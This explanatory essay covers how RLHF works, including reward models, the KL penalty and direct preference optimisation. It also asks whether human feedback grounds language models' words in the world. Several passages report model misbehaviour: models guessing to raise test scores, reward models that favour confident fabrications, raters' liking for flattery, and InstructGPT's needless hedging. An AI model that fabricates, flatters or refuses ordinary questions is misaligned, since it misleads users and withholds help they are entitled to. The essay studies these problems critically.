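# Human feedback as a substitute for ground truth in training language models, and whether capable models can be built without it

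## How language models are trained, and what "grounding" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3, which did little more than continue a text, into a model that followed instructions. Anthropic and Meta used it for early versions of Claude and for Llama 2.

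Most accounts present RLHF as a way to make a model helpful and well-mannered, but some researchers think it also helps connect the model's answers to the world. A language model learns first from text, and nothing in that stage compares a sentence with what it describes. People can use their knowledge of the world to judge an answer, so their feedback may supply part of the missing comparison. If so, removing that feedback would affect more than the model's helpfulness and manners. But people are slow, expensive and often wrong, and developers can instead use programs that check answers, other models that grade them, or scores that a model computes from its own outputs.

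### Text prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares this prediction with the token that actually came next in the document, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The penalty is 1.39 for a probability of 25%, 0.69 for 50%, and zero for 100%. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

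Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because each document supplies its own answers. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and helped to found the field of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), denies that these answers are ground truth. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argued that a text predictor has no goal, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. Patel objected that the model does make a prediction with an answer, since it guesses the next token and then adjusts to the actual one. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel is right that the training has an answer key, but the key records what somebody wrote, and the training does not measure whether the writer was correct.

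*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this problem. Suppose half of all people believe a misconception. Developers want an assistant to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Training a model only to predict text does not discourage it from doing so.

If a user types a question into a base model, a list of further questions is a reasonable continuation, since many web pages contain such lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) makes the general point that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

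### Imitation of example answers

Post-training is everything done to a model after text prediction. It usually starts with imitation. OpenAI, for example, hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and had them write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained the model on these demonstrations to produce the written answer when given the prompt.

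*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several limits of imitation. Someone has to be able to do the task well, a learner struggles to outperform the person it copies, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Most people can tell a good answer from a bad one even on subjects where they couldn't have written the good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why the method works. Some requests can only be evaluated by judgement. In another chapter, *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites the reader to pick the better one. Nobody could write a program to determine which poem is better. Other requests have a right answer that somebody could look up, such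 as who is president of the United States. RLHF treats both kinds of request the same way.

### RLHF in three steps

The first step is to collect human comparisons, which record which of two or more answers a person judged better. OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. Other projects have shown labellers two answers side by side and asked for a rating on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly discard how strongly the labeller preferred an answer and keep only which one won. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

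In the second step, developers fit a reward model. This is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard way to connect such numbers with human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If both answers have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices probable. The penalty on each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.31 if the model scored the winner 1 higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 lower.

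The formula depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt therefore leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, a known property that Rafailov and colleagues set out as a lemma. This means the scale has no zero point that marks an answer as correct or even acceptable. Given four false answers, even a perfectly fitted reward model still ranks one of them highest. The rewards also reflect the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

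The third step trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here and needed no human labels for them, since the reward model had taken over the judging. The quantity to maximise is:

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

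The starting model is normally the one produced by the imitation stage. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes answers written by the new model, divides the new model's probability for each answer by the starting model's, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model shifts towards answers that the starting model gave low probability.

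The number β sets how heavily that shift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution for the best trade-off, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). The smaller β is, the further the reward model's scores can move the model from where it started. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B the other 80%, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With β at 10, A rises only to 22%. With β at 1, it reaches 40%, at 0.5 it reaches 65%, and at 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%.

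Developers limit the reward model's control because its scores are reliable only for answers like those in the comparisons it learned from, which are roughly the kind the starting model writes. The penalty keeps the language model close to that kind of answer. It also preserves variety, since without it the model can end up producing a single high-scoring reply.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The method rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as a function of the language model's own probabilities. It then trains the model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one.

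### Three senses of "grounding"

Writers who debate whether human judgement connects a model to reality tend to use the word "grounding", but they mean quite different things by it.

Philosophers use "grounding" for reference, the relation by which a word or an internal state is about something in the world. The word "Paris" refers to a city, and so does a map of Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from Stevan Harnad, in which a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters that mean nothing to the learner, never to the things they refer to. A base model seems to be in the same position, with vectors of numbers in place of characters. Referential grounding is whatever would connect those vectors to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish it from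 four other notions that are also called grounding: links from words to sensory and motor representations, links from words to other words, the common understanding that two speakers build up in conversation, and links to a stored body of knowledge. They argue that some language models have referential grounding, particularly models that have been through RLHF, but not that such models understand anything or have any conception of truth.

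Researchers in reinforcement learning apply the word "grounded" to rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call a reward grounded when it comes from the environment and measures the effect of an action. They contrast this with human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences. If a program gives health advice, a doctor who reads the advice and marks it as sensible supplies a prejudgement, while the user's resting heart rate some months later supplies a grounded reward. People can also give grounded rewards. If a program suggests a cake recipe, someone who bakes the cake and reports that it tasted good has given a grounded reward, because the report measures a result.

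Builders of commercial systems mostly use "grounding" in a narrower sense, to mean that some source supports each claim in an answer. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as attribution of every claim to a document in a knowledge base that the user has chosen, and reserves "factuality" for agreement with commonly accepted knowledge of the world. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a test from Google, takes a similar approach. Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Other language models disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, then mark an answer accurate if the document fully supports it. A healthcare company's chatbot could pass such a test while repeating an outdated article. The broader sense, in which somebody or something checks the claim against fact, matters more to the question of whether human feedback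 can stand in for truth.

RLHF relates to each of these differently. The philosophical claim is that it helps a model's words refer to things. In engineering, it stands in for a reward that nobody knows how to write down or measure. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what the reward should be for a robot that helps around the house, and their survey covers only methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". Ordinary RLHF is therefore a substitute for a grounded reward, since labellers rate the answer and rarely see what comes of it. RLHF checks claims against fact only as far as the labellers do. OpenAI wanted honest answers as well as helpful ones, but the reward model is trained on the labellers' choices, whether or not they looked anything up.

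One of these three kinds of grounding can easily be present without the others. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is about Sydney and Australia, but it is false. A tutoring program whose reward is its pupils' exam results has a grounded reward, but it may still teach them a false rule of thumb if the rule helps them pass. A labeller may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsily written correct one. So evidence that RLHF provides one kind of grounding is not in itself evidence that it provides another, and a replacement for human feedback might do well on one kind and badly on the rest.

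### Four meanings of "without RLHF"

A claim to have trained a model "without RLHF" can mean that the training used no human comparisons, that post-training used no human labels of any kind, that no person defined success, or that the model never saw human data. Whether a capable model is possible without RLHF depends on which meaning applies.

Doing without human comparisons is the mildest of these. A developer can do so while still paying people to write thousands of example answers. Another route is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. One reason to use it is that collecting human comparisons well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip this step and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. A ready-made reward model may well have been trained on somebody else's human comparisons,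 in which case the new model still depends on human judgement indirectly. Direct preference optimisation does not qualify even in this mild sense, because it drops the reinforcement learning but keeps the human feedback.

A ban on human labels anywhere in post-training is stricter, because it also excludes example answers and answer keys that people wrote. For example, a program can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the answer in a key. This is a simple case of a verifiable reward, which a program computes without any judgement. No person rates anything during training, but if a person wrote the key, the training still uses a human label.

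Phrases such as "data-free" can mislead, because they may describe only post-training. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a technique in which one model alternates between two modes, a Challenger and a Solver, to generate an endless supply of its own training material. The paper presents this as doing away with training data entirely, but the model has already absorbed a vast amount of information in pretraining.

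The next possibility is that no person defines success. A suite of software tests can run a million times without supervision, but a programmer decided what counts as passing. People usually define grounded rewards too. Silver and Sutton imagine a user who asks a program to improve their fitness. The program's reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction adjusts the mix over time. The user still sets the goal, even though the signals come from their body. Silver and Sutton see this as an advantage, because a little human data could then steer a great deal of independent learning. To remove the human definition altogether, a developer would have to use something like an intrinsic reward, which a program computes from the model's own outputs or confidence. Even then, a researcher has to choose what to reward, such as confidence.

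Every method described so far starts with pretraining on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried training with no human data. They started with two networks whose parameters were random. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. The programs print strings of bytes when run, and the other network, the learner, is trained to predict those bytes.

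The researchers reward the generator for programs whose output pushes the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. Output the learner has already mastered hardly moves the parameters, and noise pushes them in no consistent direction, so both earn little reward. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by mixing in random bytes, from which nothing can be learned.

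Cowsik and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted natural data it had never trained on, including English text, images, speech and DNA. Its errors fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power, with exponents comparable to those from training directly on natural data. The learner improved much more slowly when they drew programs from a fixed distribution instead of a generator that adapts. The researchers used prediction error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but no parameter update used natural data.

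The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it is still some way from a capable language model. The exponent describes how quickly the error falls with more computing, not how low the error is. General structure such as copying, recursion and nesting carries over from programs to prose. The researchers distinguish this from "contingent information", the particular facts and symbols of any one body of data. Random programs cannot supply the name of the capital of France, for example. The experiment also still relied on people's ideas of success, because the researchers chose the generator's reward themselves after trying several candidates at small scale.

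## What training on human comparisons adds to a pretrained model

A base model is trained on far more text than any labeller has read, and RLHF adds only a short period of training. Ouyang and colleagues trained their largest model this way with less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Training that brief seems unlikely to have taught the model much about the world. But people strongly preferred the resulting models, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, and later experiments give a fair idea of why.

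### Picking out the behaviour people want

In OpenAI's tests, a base model sometimes continued a question instead of answering it. Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what the list named C was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, as though continuing an exam paper. It did answer the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT explained the list in two sentences, though not quite correctly.

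So GPT-3 already had much of the ability but did not use it reliably. Similarly, when the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. More than 96% of OpenAI's dataset was in English, so the labellers had apparently taught the model something general about following instructions.

In the main test, labellers compared answers to requests from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the InstructGPT model with 175 billion parameters to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. To make the comparison fairer, two researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, placed before the request, would make GPT-3 follow instructions. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the better prefix. They even preferred an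 InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The small model's win is limited evidence of its overall ability. About 57% of the requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, where a reply that does what the user asked will usually beat one that wanders off, even if the larger model knows more. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to those models 78% and 79% of the time, although it had learned from far fewer examples. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted other things.

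### Feedback on the model's own mistakes

Some of this improvement came from training the model to imitate written answers, before any training on comparisons. Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a prefix, the model trained only by imitation, and the models trained with RLHF. They preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only model of the same size about 73% of the time.

One explanation for the extra gain is that imitation shows a model only good answers. Goldberg (2023) makes this argument from learning theory in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Suppose a child learns addition from examples such as 12 + 34 = 46, in which no column adds up to more than 9. The child could conclude that one adds each column and writes down the results, since every example fits that rule. If the child can try 27 + 15 = 312 and hear that it is wrong, the child learns that the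 rule is wrong too. Similarly, when a model writes its own answers, a judge sees the mistakes it tends to make, and training can make them less probable. Goldberg's theoretical argument assumes that the judge is always truthful.

InstructGPT's 73% is consistent with this explanation, but the comparisons also covered more than twice as many prompts as the written answers did, which may also have contributed to the result. Most of the answers labellers compared came from the imitation-only models, so much of the feedback concerned an earlier version's mistakes. Labellers could also correct only the mistakes that came up in training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its meditative state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few of the training prompts contained false premises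 for the model to learn to challenge them.

Goldberg also considers a more popular argument for reinforcement learning, which is that imitation penalises a model for departing from the labeller's exact words, even if its own wording is just as good. He was never convinced that this matters much, since imitation works well in practice.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, argued in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023 that imitation can teach a model to make things up. Berkeley News published the lecture as a podcast episode, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Schulman attributed some fabrications to "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its own uncertainty. Goldberg wrote a longer version of the argument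 the same month.

Suppose a labeller writes the correct answer to a question about an obscure film. If the base model has already learned that fact, training teaches it to report facts it has learned. If it hasn't, training still pushes it to give the confident answer. The model might harmlessly memorise this one fact, but developers want the training to generalise, and here that means producing plausible names with no knowledge behind them. The labeller can't avoid this by choosing different questions, because nobody can see which facts the model has learned. Writing "I don't know" as the example answer could instead teach the model to withhold facts it has learned. Goldberg adds that a developer who trains a model to copy ChatGPT's answers will run into both problems, because the two models have learned different facts.

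Reward works differently because it scores the model's own answer. Invented answers are usually wrong, so over many questions a model does better by answering from what it has learned or by abstaining. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p)c, which is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If c is 3, the model should answer only when p is above 75%.

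Goldberg concedes that training a model to abstain is hard to get right. If the model never produces "I don't know", there are no such answers to reward, so developers may have to start with some written examples of abstaining. The model may then abstain too often.

One objection in the comments under Goldberg's essay was that Schulman's argument seems to assume training too light to change the model's stored knowledge. If training adjusts every parameter, the model might learn the missing fact, as it does in pretraining. That is possible, and Goldberg had already allowed for memorised facts, but how much of the training becomes knowledge and how much becomes habit is an empirical question.

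The other objection was that in OpenAI's own results, the RLHF models made up information more often than the imitation-only models. A chart in the InstructGPT paper shows this, although the paper also reports that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to certain tasks, against 41% for GPT-3. Another reader replied that the difference between the RLHF and imitation-only models was small and appeared only at the largest model size. I don't think either side's numbers settle the matter, because they come from tasks such as summarising, where making things up means adding information that isn't in the supplied text.

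Goldberg's argument is about questions a model must answer from memory, and Goldberg agrees that imitation works well for tasks based on a supplied text.

OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to make models repeat common misconceptions, are more relevant. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give that reply instead of a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. That result would follow from Schulman's argument, but also from the simpler explanation that InstructGPT is better at following instructions.

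The argument also depends on the judge being able to recognise an invented answer. A labeller who doesn't know the film may well reward the made-up title, and raters have other weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery. Goldberg even proposed replacing the human judge with a second model, which would check whether the first model's answer means the same as a correct answer written by a person. So Schulman and Goldberg argue for training on rewards, and human comparisons are only one source of rewards.

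Training on human comparisons can make a model too cautious or too confident, depending on what labellers reward. OpenAI told its labellers to favour epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a reward model favours long, confident answers and the language model learns to produce detailed fabrications.

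### Why models still guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because of how they are usually scored. The problem starts in pretraining, because a model that cannot tell a true statement from a false one will sometimes produce the false one. For many isolated facts, such as a stranger's birthday, there is no pattern to help it. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". This makes c zero in the formula above, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Developers who want high test scores therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

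Even partial credit may not fix this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives the example of WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with minor inventions. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate the rankings, and think adding specialised tests for invented claims would not be enough.

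AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This makes c equal to 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

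By autumn 2026 these rates varied widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it got about 5% wrong and declined about 37%. Opus 5.5's overall score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right, got 17% wrong and declined 17%. Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon but scored six points lower because it made more than three times as many errors.

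In one generation, a developer can greatly reduce how often its models guess at questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut this rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports slightly higher rates for the next release, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures reflect everything the companies did in training, so they don't isolate the effect of human comparisons. They do show that models can learn to decline, and that several of the most capable ones still guess about half the time when they don't know the answer.

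The incentives have begun to shift slightly. In the October 2026 version of its overall ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight and avoiding invented answers 5%. If the 5% component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and declines the rest would raise its overall score by 0.1 points by guessing correctly on one more question, and lower it by 0.1 points by guessing wrong. In this part of the ranking, at least, a model no longer gains by guessing at everything.

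### What RLHF takes away

At first, RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and translating French to English. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, worked less well. It sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

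A less visible loss is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it assigns a 70% probability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that post-training made its calibration much worse.

The formulas for the two kinds of training suggest why RLHF can make a model's probabilities less accurate. In text prediction, a model minimises its average penalty by giving each token the probability with which it really occurs. RLHF instead multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. If β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.5, the first answer's probability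 rises to about 95%, although the answer is no more likely to be true.

Some of the lost information can be recovered. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested the calibration of chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by grouping their answers by confidence and measuring each group's accuracy. GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. Users may therefore get a better estimate of how sure such a model is by asking it than by reading those probabilities.

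The same arithmetic also reduces variety. If ten equally good wordings of an answer each start with a probability of 10%, and the reward model scores one of them half a point higher, then with β at 0.1 that wording ends up with about 94% of the probability and the other nine share the rest. This doesn't matter to someone who wants the capital of Australia, but someone who asks for ten story ideas may get the same idea ten times.

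RLHF can also make a model less likely to ask what the user meant. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) compared how often language models and people use conversational "grounding", the moves by which speakers establish that they understand each other, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements. The models made fewer of these moves than people did and tended to reply as if that understanding already existed. Training on preference data reduced the moves further.

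InstructGPT's training set-up suggests one reason for the loss of clarifying questions. The model received a request, wrote one reply and got its reward. A clarifying question helps only by improving the next reply, but the episode ended before the model could write it. A labeller comparing a question with a complete answer based on a lucky guess would probably prefer the answer. Developers could change this by rewarding whole conversations, so the loss may come more from how they collected the comparisons than from human judgement itself.

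### How much of this is ability?

The most direct evidence on ability comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which compares GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions test, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The score on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, a gain of only seven questions out of 60.

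Multiple-choice questions suit this comparison because they hardly require a model to work out what the user wants, but for the same reason they don't test most of what RLHF is for. OpenAI did not compare the models on written answers because the RLHF model would probably have had an advantage from being better at following instructions. A model might know enough to write a good essay but respond to an essay question by adding more questions, which wouldn't be much use to a student.

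If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability, a developer should need very little further training to turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* (2023) tested this idea, which it named the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The researchers trained a base model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent style, and used no human comparisons. On separate test prompts, people judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, a result that *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on summarising scientific literature, cites in discussing the hypothesis. Training on 1,000 examples was thus enough for LIMA to match or beat GPT-4 on many prompts, though people preferred GPT-4's answers more than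 half the time.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further and changed no parameters. Its method places instructions and a few example exchanges before the user's request, which makes a base model behave much like an assistant. The paper also compared base models with their tuned versions token by token. The two usually favoured the same next token, and most of the differences were in style, such as transitional phrases and safety disclaimers.

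These results show that a little training or a good prompt can produce much of an assistant's behaviour, but they don't rule out that longer post-training adds more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies support the hypothesis only "to a certain degree" and never measure how much of post-training is superficial.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is vague. Supporters have cited small numbers of examples, small numbers of changed parameters and clever prompts, which are three different measures of how little a model needs. Critics have exploited the lack of a definition for words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length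 of the shortest program that can produce it. This could put examples, parameter changes and prompts on one scale. Researchers can also test for new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after training, but they have done this mainly for training with rewards computed by checkers.

Models much stronger than GPT-3 can still be hard to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. At the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". These are one commentator's impression and one executive's remark, and neither identifies RLHF as the cause. But GPT-3 had a similar problem in 2022, when it could explain the program but half the time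 wrote an exam question instead. Human comparisons did a great deal to fix that, but judging by the exam scores, they appear to have added little to the model's knowledge.

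## Whether human judgement connects a model's words to the world

Even if human comparisons teach a model few new facts, they might affect what its words are about. When a person writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the sentence is about a city and a country. A base model can produce the same sentence after learning only which words tend to follow which, and philosophers disagree about whether its sentence is about anything. Some think training on human judgements can connect the model's words to the world.

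### The symbol grounding problem

Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist behind the Chinese dictionary example, set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. The AI programs of the time moved symbols around according to rules, and the symbols meant something to the programmers but apparently nothing to the program. Harnad argues that some words have to connect to things through the senses and the body. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he gives the example of "apples", which is directly grounded for somebody who can recognise and handle apples. Harnad and colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions, but a model trained only on text doesn't have even those.

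Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns well enough to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what the words stand for. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

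A modern language model would give better advice than the octopus, because it was trained on a lot of text about bears and sticks. But useful advice doesn't settle whether the model means anything by its words, since they might have meaning only for the reader. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, repeats the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls on a beach. A passer-by could learn some history from the sentence, but the ant has not said anything about Nero.

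### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model differs from the ant, even if it has no body or camera. They posted their paper in April 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. They rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which an internal state represents something because of the job that the state has acquired. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

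1. A state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing, and if a process such as evolution or learning kept the state because it carried that information.
2. Some states inside a language model carry information about the world, because the people who wrote its training text were describing the world.
3. Training on judgements of factual accuracy keeps some of these states because they carry that information.
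4. So some states of a model trained in this way are about the world, and so are the sentences that they help to produce.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, as any effect does about its cause. Unlike a representation, smoke can't be mistaken. Selection is supposed to explain how representations can be. Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when a fly passes, and they exist today because they helped earlier frogs catch flies. If they fire at a speck of dirt, they have failed to do what they were selected for, so the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Learning can select responses in a similar way within one animal's lifetime.

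Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can carry information about the world, pointing to how much people learn from each other. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it when they talk. The form of a text can also reflect some of the world's structure. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the verbs come in the same order as the events. A model trained on such text passes on people's testimony, as people do when they repeat what others have told them.

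Harnad replied that the chain can't consist entirely of testimony. A blind person can learn about colour from sighted people because the blind person has plenty of other direct experience to connect the words to, whereas a text-only model has none. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people's words makes text-only models substantially different from animals. But they argue that linking the word "apple" to a sensory representation only links one representation to another, and a theory still has to explain what makes the sensory representation about apples.

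That doesn't fully answer Harnad, who requires an ability to recognise and handle the apples themselves. The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Harnad asks what would make words mean something to the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of its states are about things, as cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. Harnad admitted he had only skimmed the paper, but two years later, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he still held that a robotic capacity to act on the things words refer to is essential.

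### Training on truthfulness

It is harder to show that training selects states for tracking the world. In text prediction, a state helps if it leads the model to give the actual next token a higher probability, whether or not the document is true. Grindrod imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model could probably learn to continue texts in that language very well, so success at prediction does not show that a model's states have the function of tracking anything outside the text.

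Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human judgements can supply that function. Their simplified example starts with a model that already follows instructions. Judges compare pairs of its answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood each contains. Direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more probable.

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, the two answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the judge picks Canberra. The penalty that training reduces is:

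−log sigmoid(β × [log(p(winner) / p₀(winner)) − log(p(loser) / p₀(loser))])

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability before this training, and β again limits how far the model moves. The penalty starts at 0.69 because p and p₀ are equal at first. If the probability of Canberra rises from 30% to 90% and that of Sydney falls from 30% to 10%, the penalty drops to 0.29 when β is 0.5.

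A state that carries information about which city is Australia's capital would help the model make this change for many differently worded questions. Training would therefore strengthen the state because of the information it carries, and on the teleosemantic view the state would acquire the function of carrying that information. If the state later led the model to answer "Sydney", it would be failing to perform that function. The model's answer would then have a standard of correctness that depends on facts about Australia, and not just on what people tend to write.

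In the formula, facts about Australia affect training only through the judge's choice of winner, and the calculation would be the same if the judge had chosen the more fluent answer. The argument therefore holds only if judges choose answers because they are true. In ordinary RLHF, labellers weigh accuracy alongside helpfulness, tone and much else. The argument may still apply to any states that training keeps because they improve accuracy, but the simplified case doesn't establish how many of those a commercial model has.

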